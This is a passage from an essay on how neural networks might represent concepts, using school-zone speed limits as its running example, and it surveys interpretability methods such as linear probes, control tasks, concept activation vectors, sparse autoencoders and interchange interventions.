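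Fel and colleagues propose that each patch's vector is a sum of several mixtures. A patch showing part of a rabbit might lie near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. Each mixture has the form α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, where the v's are landmark vectors and the α's are zero or more and add up to 1. The mixture therefore stays inside a convex region with landmarks at its corners. Attention, the operation by which these networks combine information from different patches, computes mixtures of this kind, and the network adds up the results of several such operations. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues call their proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. They connect it to Gärdenfors, with the landmarks as prototypes.

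Their evidence is suggestive. With about ten landmarks per image, they reconstructed the patch vectors more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did. They also found that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a path through neighbouring real vectors stays inside it. This second finding is somewhat at odds with their proposal, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the straight line. They account for this by supposing that different images use different sets of regions. They call the results preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. Even if they are right, a layer's activations don't generally show which regions were added together, because different regions can have the same sum.

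### Lattices and functions

A concept might also take mathematical forms other than regions and directions. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) describes four approaches, and Gärdenfors's similarity spaces belong to only one of them.

The oldest goes back to Aristotle and treats concepts as the result of ignoring differences. Its modern form, formal concept analysis, starts from a table of things and their properties. A formal concept is a pair. Its extent is a set of things, its intent is a set of properties, the intent contains exactly the properties that everything in the extent shares, and the extent contains exactly the things that have them all. (This is a much thinner notion than a concept that guides inference.) Take three streets:

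| Street | Designated | Has a beacon | Has railings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | yes | yes | yes |
| Harbour road | yes | yes | no |
| Mill Lane, with a nursery | no | no | yes |

Elm Street and the harbour road form a formal concept because they are the only streets with both a designation and a beacon. Elm Street and Mill Lane, the only streets with railings, form another. Elm Street alone forms a third because only it has all three properties, and the three streets together form a fourth, with no shared properties. These four formal concepts make up a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a smallest concept that includes both and a largest concept that is included in both.

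The lattice has no separate concept of designation because designation and the beacon always occur together in this table. If we add Church Road, which has a designation and a sign but no beacon, a new formal concept appears. Its extent is Elm Street, the harbour road and Church Road, and its only property is "designated". The shortcut problem also arises because designation and the beacon always occur together in the training data.

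*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) connects lattices with the linear hypothesis. Each property is a direction with a threshold, which defines a half-space, and a concept with several properties is the overlap of their half-spaces. Adding a property shrinks this region, just as it shrinks the extent. Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always yield a lattice, but so does any yes-or-no table of properties, even an arbitrary one. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments, which use five areas of WordNet, such as animals and food. Xiong takes the results as evidence that language models' embeddings contain the right lattices. However, GPT-4o supplied the table of properties used as the answer key, so part of the agreement may be agreement between language models.

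The functional approach suits the school zone best. Otsuka's example is healthy food. Kale, lentils and whole grains don't look alike, and a list of healthy foods doesn't explain what belongs on it. But if a function maps each food to its calories, fibre and protein, healthy foods are all those it maps to the region where calories are low and fibre and protein are high. For the school zone, the function would map a place and a time to the facts that the ordinance mentions. A network would have to learn this function, which contains everything one needs to know about the law.

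Otsuka's remaining approach defines a concept by what stays the same under a group of changes. For example, a face is still the same face when we see it from another angle. A street's designation as a school zone likewise stays the same when it rains, when night falls or when someone repaints the fence.

*Algebraic and Geometrical Structures of Concepts* seeks to connect the algebraic and geometric forms. It draws on the neo-Kantian idea that a concept limits what is possible. In algebra these limits appear as lattices, and in geometry as manifolds, which are curved surfaces inside a larger space. In Texas, for instance, the reduced school speed limit can't apply on a road that nobody has designated for it, so real situations fill only part of the space of conceivable ones.

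### A school-zone rule in two units

A small example shows how simple such a representation can be. At each moment, the network receives four inputs, each either 0 or 1. *Start* is 1 when the car passes the sign at the beginning of a zone, and *end* is 1 when it passes the sign at the end. *Beacon* is 1 when the beacon is flashing, and *children* is 1 when children are nearby.

The first unit is a memory. Its output z becomes 1 when 2·start + previous z − end is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight cases:

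| start | previous z | end | sum | new z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the car passes no sign, z keeps its value. A start sign switches it on and an end sign switches it off. If both signs stand at the same spot, because one zone begins where another ends, the start sign correctly takes precedence.

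The second unit applies the reduced limit when 2z + beacon + children is at least 3:

| z | beacon | children | sum | reduced limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The limit applies only inside a zone, when a beacon is flashing or a crowd of children is present. This is simpler than any real statute, but changing the weights changes the rule. The basic Texas rule would give children zero weight and require z + beacon to be at least 2.

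Suppose two cars' cameras show the same picture of asphalt, parked cars and two children on the pavement, with no sign. The first car has passed a start sign, so its sum is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the limit applies. The second car hasn't, so its sum is 1 and the limit doesn't apply. The networks give different answers for the same current frame because z carries information that the frame doesn't show. In terms of the linear hypothesis, the second unit has w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −3, so the cases where the limit applies lie on one side of a flat boundary. The pair of ordinary units that made the step at the sign can also produce both thresholds.

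So a tiny network can hold a simplified school-zone rule. But a person chose these weights by hand, so the example doesn't show that training would produce such a rule.

The four inputs here are also clean zeros and ones, which a camera doesn't supply. If the drivers in the recordings slow down mainly for children, a unit that responds to children and ignores z would fit the data almost as well.

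The memory is also fragile, because z tracks the signs the network has detected, while the law applies to a stretch of road. If a lorry hides the start sign, z stays at 0 through the whole zone. If the car turns into a side street before it reaches the end sign, z stays at 1 on a road outside the zone.

### Gathering scattered cases

A sceptic may object that someone has already picked the right inputs for the example. Members of a legal or functional category vary widely in appearance, so the streets where a school speed limit applies don't form a coherent region in the space of raw images. The usual reply is that a network has many layers, and each can bring scattered cases closer together.

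Suppose a car drives in both Texas and California, always on streets with the right signs. Let t be 1 in Texas and 0 in California, f be 1 when the beacon is flashing, and c be 1 when children are present. In simplified form, the limit applies in Texas when f is 1 and in California when c is 1. No single direction and threshold can represent this rule. The limit applies when (t, f, c) is (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) but not when it is (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0), and both pairs have the midpoint (½, ½, ½). If a flat boundary separated the pairs, that midpoint would have to lie on both sides of it, which is impossible.

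One extra layer solves the problem. Let u be 1 when t + f is at least 2, and let v be 1 when (1 − t) + c is at least 2; otherwise each is 0. Every case in which the limit applies maps to (u, v) = (1, 0) or (0, 1), and every other case maps to (0, 0). The condition u + v ≥ 1 separates the two groups, so cases at opposite corners of the input space now lie on the same side of a line.

In a 2018 paper on deep convolutional networks, the type that long dominated image recognition, the philosopher Cameron Buckner called this kind of process transformational abstraction. Each layer of such a network transforms its input so that differences irrelevant to the category, such as an object's position or angle, count for less. Buckner used this to explain how a general category could come from particular perceptions, which had puzzled empiricists since Locke. If he is right, a late layer can represent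 the harbour road and the suburban avenue close together, however different their camera images are.

The reply fails when the inputs are identical, because no number of layers can separate two frames that match pixel for pixel. Likewise, if an early layer gives two streets the same vector, perhaps because it has discarded a small sign at the edge of the picture, no later layer working only from that vector can separate them. The memory unit avoids this limit only because its previous value is an additional input.

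A large enough network can learn to group any finite set of distinct examples in one region of activation space, even a hundred streets picked at random. But that region wouldn't help the network place the next street picked, whereas a region for school zones should include a newly designated school zone without further training.

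## The case that networks learn categories of their own

A network could group streets in a way that also works for streets that weren't in its training data, without matching the legal categories. A third view builds on this possibility. It holds that trained networks form real categories, perhaps as regions or directions in activation space, but that the training task determines which categories form, and people may have no word for them.

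### Human and non-human concepts

Many machine learning researchers assume that a network that does what people do must have developed the same concepts and must store them in individual units. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examined the evidence for both assumptions. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. In his account, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes how the concept affects the network's predictions.

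His example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on the shapes that define them, cues that people also use (shoelaces), cues that people ignore (a texture typical of sweaters), or accidents of the dataset, such as a background colour. For a school zone, the defining feature is the designation, and a crossing guard is a cue that people use. The spacing of parked cars where parents wait might be a cue that people ignore. Low sun might be an accident of the dataset if the recording cars mostly passed schools in the morning.

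Freiesleben thinks networks use all of these. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one image task to another with little new data, which wouldn't work if the network had learned only accidental patterns. But people and networks can't be relying on exactly the same features, or a classifier wouldn't have mistaken Chollet's panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that some of the patterns behind such errors reliably predict the right label in new, natural images, though people don't use them. On his account, the network gives these patterns too much weight, since the animal's shape should have counted for more than its texture. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

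His case against storage in single units concerns a well-known method that compares where in an image a unit is most active with where people have marked an object. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either covers. Its developers counted a score of 4% as a match, and the best examples they showed reached only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing matched units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. This is a good argument against looking for a school-zone unit, but not against a direction spread over many units. The evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers, so we can infer little from it about which concepts a driving network would have.

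### Cues that merely accompany the answer

Shortcuts are one reason to expect mismatched categories. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. A standard example is a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Geirhos and colleagues noted related findings in animal psychology and education, so the problem may not be limited to machines.

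According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks also tend to learn easy features in place of the ones that define an object, as long as the easy ones are enough to classify correctly. A driving network may therefore learn to recognize a school zone by its pedestrians instead of its sign, because a pedestrian may stay in view for many frames, while the sign is small and passes quickly. More recordings don't help if pedestrians and school zones occur together in those too.

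Learning by imitation adds another difficulty, because a driver's actions affect what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well. It drives badly on the road because the light stays off until the car brakes. The other network, whose images leave out the dashboard, drives better despite having less information.

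They produced the same effect in experiments by printing the player's previous move on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, the network that could see the previous move was better at predicting an expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, but it scored worse when it played. They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one network received the car's past positions and the other didn't:

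| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied widely, but every driving measure supports the same conclusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls causal confusion the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to guide a network towards the right cues, still describes causal confusion as common.

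A network needs memory to retain the school zone sign, but that memory can also hold the car's recent speeds. In the recordings, a car doing 20 mph in the middle of a zone is nearly always doing 20 mph a moment later. "Keep the current speed" is therefore an accurate prediction almost everywhere except at the sign, but a car that follows this rule and enters the zone at 35 mph will stay at 35.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by intervention. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where the candidate subsets lead to the most disagreement, or let the network act using different subsets and compare the scores. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, the method needs a short list of meaningful inputs, which a camera doesn't supply. Asking an expert also reveals only what causes that expert to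 act, which may be a child rather than the school zone sign.

### An invented example

Suppose a town has 1,000 street segments, of which 100 are school zones with the reduced limit in force. Suppose also that a driving network has formed the category "slow street with pedestrians", and the car slows down exactly when a street falls into it.

| | In the network's category | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
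| School zones | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other streets | 110 | 790 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The category catches 90% of the school zones, but only 90 of its 200 members, or 45%, are school zones.

Many reasonable tests would miss the difference. A tester who drives only through school zones sees the car slow down in nine out of ten. If the tester picks just ten of them at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that the car slows in all ten. A test with equal numbers of school zones and other streets gives about 89% correct, since the category also leaves out 790 of the 900 other streets. The overlap score from the single-unit research, applied to streets instead of image areas, would be 90/210, or 43%, which is higher than the best examples in that work. (Methods for finding concepts in activations have their own trouble separating categories that overlap this much.)

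Even disabling the category might not reveal the mistake. The car would stop slowing in 90 of the 100 school zones, so the category would seem to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing school zones. To catch the mistake, researchers would have to notice that the car had also stopped slowing on 110 other streets. Comparing the car with human drivers might not help either, because people also slow down on crowded market streets.

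The streets that best distinguish the two categories are those that belong to one but not the other. They include the ten missed school zones, perhaps wide roads with a flashing beacon and nobody on foot, and the 110 slow streets with pedestrians but no school limit. If a tester draws equal numbers of streets from the four inner cells of the table, the network's category will give the right answer exactly half the time, no better than chance. On a random sample of all the streets it would score 88%, slightly below the 90% that a car would score if it never recognised a school zone.

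### Do good predictors converge?

Mismatches like this should be rare if the structure of the world leads different learners to the same categories. John Wentworth calls his version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, and *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* outlines his plan to test it. He starts from the premise that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. For example, predicting how a gas will affect the rest of a machine requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the details of individual molecules. Wentworth claims that most systems have small summaries like this, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, a driving network should learn something like our categories of child, car and road.

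*Abstractions are not Natural* argues, against this view, that minds converge on the same abstractions only when they already have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. Its example is a game on a 6-by-6 pixel grid. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the rim white and the middle black. If both have too little memory to treat every pixel separately, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". In reply, Wentworth agreed that a narrow agent may use only some of the natural abstractions, but said that it would count against his hypothesis if capable, general-purpose agents failed to converge. A driving network is a narrow agent in this sense, so it could lack the concept of a school zone even if his hypothesis is right.

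Chess provides some evidence that networks converge on human concepts. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats the general question as open, but quotes a 2021 study that found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself. But those concepts help to win games, whereas learning the exact boundary of a school zone helps a network copy drivers only if the drivers respect that boundary.

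Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, the researchers found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. Stronger language models tended to agree more with vision models.

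The agreement looks weaker in larger collections. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared which ten items each model placed nearest to a given item. Vision and language models overlapped by 13.5% with 1,024 pairs and by 0.8% with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some detail does seem to be shared, since within a single category of object, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. How much detail they share matters here because a network needs detail to tell a school zone from a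 market street full of pedestrians.

Other researchers have questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs to measure chance agreement. Wider networks scored higher even on shuffled pairs, and deeper ones scored higher because they had more layers from which to pick the best match. After correction, most of the trend in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items were neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend. When they used fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also argue that at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found arose because the ten nearest items lie closer together in a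 larger collection, which makes the test stricter.

Even complete convergence between networks wouldn't show that they had converged on our categories. Two driving networks trained on the same recordings might both settle on "slow street with pedestrians" rather than "school zone". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues similarly that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about and so risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. Agreement about the scene also need not extend to decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in how they process their input, and that the similarity did not extend to the computation that turns the input into a decision. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, so a good part of the similarity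 comes from the shared design.

### A category made by ordinance

Legal categories are a hard case for both convergence hypotheses, because an authority can change them without changing anything else in the street. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of land ownership, which in American law traditionally extended upward indefinitely, until aeroplanes made this impractical and the law changed. Wentworth answered that legal definitions are only proxies for natural concepts, and that people are bad at writing them down.

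For school zones, the natural concept might be a place where children are likely to step into the road. A network that had learned this would have the real concept, and the ordinance would be a rough approximation to it. This is reasonable as a claim about safety, but it doesn't help with the limit. Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, whereas a legislature can draw the edge of a school zone at 500 feet or at 490. Nothing about children or traffic favors one of these distances over the other, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn the legal one unless something in its training data depends on it.

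Another commenter suggested that an unnatural category can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere, and Wentworth agreed. Once a council designates a street as a school zone, signs go up, the police can issue fines, and some drivers slow down. The designation then helps to predict many things, including the speed of cars that have not yet reached the children. How much of this a driving network picks up depends on the drivers it learns from. If they brake at a school-zone beacon even when the pavement is empty, tracking the beacon helps the network predict their braking.

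## What it takes to show that a category is in the activations

Researchers can look inside a driving network to see whether it tracks the beacon, but the three views disagree about what would show that it has the category. Someone who takes concepts to be directions in activation space may be satisfied with a direction that separates school zones from other streets, if moving the activations along it changes the car's plan. A sceptic will ask whether the network itself uses that direction. Someone who expects networks to form their own categories will ask whether the direction stands for school zones or for slow streets with pedestrians. Researchers have several methods, and the weaker ones leave most of these questions open.

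### Linear probes

The simplest method is a linear probe. A researcher runs recorded drives through the trained network, saves one layer's activations h for each frame, and uses city records to label each frame as inside or outside a school zone. She then trains a small classifier on the activations and labels, without changing the network, and tests it on other frames. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes

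p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the car is in a school zone. Training sets w and b. Since p is above one half exactly when w·h + b is above zero, the probe looks for the direction and threshold that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, attached similar linear models to the layers of object detectors of the kind used in cars, with concepts such as "eye".

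If a probe works on streets that were not in its training data, the layer contains information that correlates with the label and that a flat boundary can pick out. The network may still not use that information. Later layers might not depend on the direction w, in which case removing it would not change the planned speed.

### High accuracy from a useless probe

Most driving happens outside school zones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test frames, or 5%, come from inside one. A probe that outputs "no" for every frame is right 9,500 times, so it is 95% accurate without reading anything from the activations. A second probe finds 450 of the 500 school-zone frames and wrongly flags 950 of the others. It is right on 450 + 8,550 = 9,000 frames, so it is only 90% accurate, even though it is better at detecting school zones.

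Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, corrects this. It gives the useless probe (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% and the second probe 90%. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random school-zone frame a higher score than a random other frame, with ties counting half. A probe with a constant output gets 0.5. But neither measure shows how often an alarm is false. Only 450 of the second probe's 1,400 alarms, or 32%, are correct, so it would be weak evidence that the network recognises school zones in traffic.

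Those 500 frames are also less evidence than they seem, because they could all come from two passes through a school zone. At 25 mph, a car takes about 27 seconds to drive through a 1,000-foot zone, and a camera that records ten frames a second captures about 270 frames in that time. If frames from the same pass end up in both the training and test data, the probe can succeed by recognising the street. The researcher should therefore test the probe on streets that don't appear in the training data.

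### Scrambled labels and other controls

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language network, to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the random labels follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

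| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy on the real labels than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

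For a driving network, the researcher could give each street a fixed random label. A high score on these labels would show that the probe can recognise individual streets. The control assumes that this ability belongs to the probe rather than the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, after its own method scored 74.48% on random labels even though other tests had suggested it was the most selective of the methods compared. In a driving network, the activations themselves might make streets easy to tell apart, because a network can hardly drive without registering its surroundings.

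A more serious limitation of scrambled labels is that they can't show whether a probe detects the property itself or something that regularly occurs with it. Fences are correlated with the real school-zone labels but not with the random ones, so a probe that detects only fences would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property under test, which is too strong a conclusion in such cases.

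A better control shuffles the labels only among cases that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting a vector from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For school zones, the researcher could group streets by fences, buildings and pedestrians, and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe that detected only fences would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

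Another control is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Much of the image survives in its activations, so a probe can perform surprisingly well on them even though the network has learned nothing about driving. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network than on the untrained one is evidence of learning.

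The most important control for school zones is a classifier trained on the scene's appearance. Its inputs are the camera images with signs and beacons masked, and perhaps a list of the buildings and people in view. It should also get the car's recent speeds, because drivers slow down in school zones and the probe might just be detecting speed. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network represents more than the usual surroundings of a school zone. If the probe does better, the network may only be better at extracting information from appearance. The clearest comparison uses streets where appearance doesn't help, so that the classifier performs at chance.

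### Concept activation vectors

The direction a probe finds may be unrelated to the network's plan. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which add a test of whether the output is sensitive to that direction. The philosopher Tim Räz describes the method in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023). The user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples, then finds the flat boundary that best separates their activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the examples of the concept.

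Let f(h) be the amount by which the network plans to slow down, given activations h. The sensitivity on an input x is the derivative of f along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε = ∇f(h)·v.

Here ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes with each activation. The overall score is the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive. If a tiny step along v would make the car slow down more in 180 of 200 street scenes, the score is 90%.

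The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of a thousandth of a mile per hour counts as much as one of ten. And if f is roughly linear, ∇f(h) is nearly the same for every input, so almost any direction will score close to 0% or 100%, including one learned from two random sets of frames. The researcher has to compare v with many such random directions before drawing any conclusion from a high score.

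The method can also miss a rule that the network does follow. In the two-unit network described earlier, the reduced limit switches on when a weighted sum reaches 3. Away from that threshold, a tiny increase in the memory unit's output changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. Switching the memory fully on can still change the answer. A legal limit might produce a step like this. A positive score shows that the plan responds to small changes along v, but the plan may still respond to larger changes when the score is low.

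### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept activation vectors can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are the directions in a learned dictionary and z lists how much of each direction to use. Training reduces the error ‖h − Dz‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero, either by penalising their total size or by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero entries. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the vector has numbers, as it did in the study of DINOv2.

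Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that give it the highest values. This suits the view that networks form their own categories, because the dictionary may contain a feature that nobody would have thought to label. But a researcher still has to name the feature, and could easily call it "school zone" when it stands for "slow street with pedestrians" if the top examples happen to show streets near schools. The absence of a school-zone feature would also prove little, because the network might represent the zone through several features together.

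It is also unclear whether these features are better than plain probes at finding a category we can already name. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They also trained probes on the full activations using five ordinary methods. They then chose the best method on validation data and checked whether including the sparse-autoencoder probes among the options improved the test result.

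In ordinary conditions, a sparse-autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding such probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no meaningful gain in harder conditions, with as few as two training examples or with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples. They then compared a single sparse-autoencoder probe directly with a plain one when up to half the training labels were wrong, or when the test text differed from the training text, and the plain probe was usually the better choice.

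Kantamneni and colleagues also found shortcuts among the selected features. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected features responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Using only the feature for living rooms raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024. A sparse autoencoder can make such a mistake easier to see, though they could get similar insights from simpler methods. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may help with other tasks, and cite a 2024 study in which Marks and colleagues used the features to find and remove bias in classifiers. Their result is a good reason to try a plain probe first when the category is known in advance, but it is less informative about the search for categories that have no name.

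### Which concept did the method find?

Räz argues that methods like these don't establish which concept a network has, because they specify or recognise concepts through limited sets of examples. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for a network includes at least some inferential relations, such as that cats are animals and usually have four legs. Any finite sample of the extension is consistent with many meanings. In his example, a unit responds to the part of a picture where people see an aeroplane, but the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

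A few hundred frames from school zones fit several categories, including "designated by an authority", "near a brick building with a fence" and "where drivers tend to brake". Picking the best match from a list of candidates doesn't show which category the network uses, because that category may not be on the list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same objection to choosing the best available explanation in science, since the available explanations may all be false.

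Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. If a concept activation vector and a picture optimised to activate a unit suggest the same concept, we should be more confident than if we had only one of them. He takes the idea from population biology, where its slogan is "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Independence is hard to get here because two methods that use the same recorded streets are exposed to the same coincidences, so both may detect the fence rather than the school zone.

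Räz's other remedy, synthetic data, deals with this more directly. In a simulated town, a researcher can put fences on half the school zones and half the other streets, and vary the beacons and pedestrians separately. Räz would also label the intermediate concepts, such as body parts in pictures of animals, and he considers choosing a principled labelling system one of the main difficulties. That choice is unusually easy for school zones, because the ordinance already lists the conditions. Simulated streets may still look different enough from real ones to produce different activations, so the result needs checking on real recordings.

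### Changing the activations

Interventions test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activations and watching what the network then does. One kind swaps part of an activation vector between two inputs. Call the input whose activations we change the base and the other input the source. If w has length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) w.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (3, 4). The component along w is 2 for the base and 5 for the source, so h′ = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). The component of h′ along w is 5, the same as the source's, and its component perpendicular to w is the same as the base's.

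Another kind erases the direction:

h′ = h − (w·h) w.

For the base above, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along w is zero. No later layer that works only from h′ can recover how far the original vector extended in that direction.

A swap is most informative when the researcher has written down a rule in advance. In the two-unit network's rule, the reduced limit applies inside a zone if a beacon is flashing or children are present. The base could be a car that has passed no start sign, with a flashing beacon visible on a neighbouring road, and the source a car that has passed a start sign. Swapping the "inside a zone" direction from the source into the base should make the base car slow down. With no beacon and no children, the same swap should have no effect. A direction that only means "slow down" would fail this second test because it would slow the car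 in both cases.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the rule's output. Researchers often don't know w beforehand, so they train a mapping from the activations to new coordinates, one or more of which should correspond to the rule's variable. Distributed alignment search, the standard procedure, adjusts the mapping until the swaps have the predicted effects. This makes the test powerful, but the mapping may create the agreement it is supposed to detect.

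### Mappings that fit almost anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The theorem requires that the possible inputs be countable, that every layer keep different inputs distinct, and that each layer be able to produce every output. The network also needs enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the variable from them and then choose activations that produce the required answer, so the mapping can contain the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

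Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem, because the mappings also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm for this task contains a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned no English.

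Linear mappings followed the model's real ability much more closely during the model's training, and came near to a perfect match only once that training was complete. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the training sentences, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names. A mapping trained on forty streets could likewise learn facts about the particular buildings on them.

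Restricting the mapping to linear functions isn't enough, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear mapping can still join two directions that the network never connects, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose a driving network has two activations. The first is 1 when a school building is in view and −1 when none is, but no later layer uses it. The second sets how much the car slows down and depends only on pedestrians. With no pedestrians about, the activations are (1, 0) when a school building is in view and (−1, 0) when none is.

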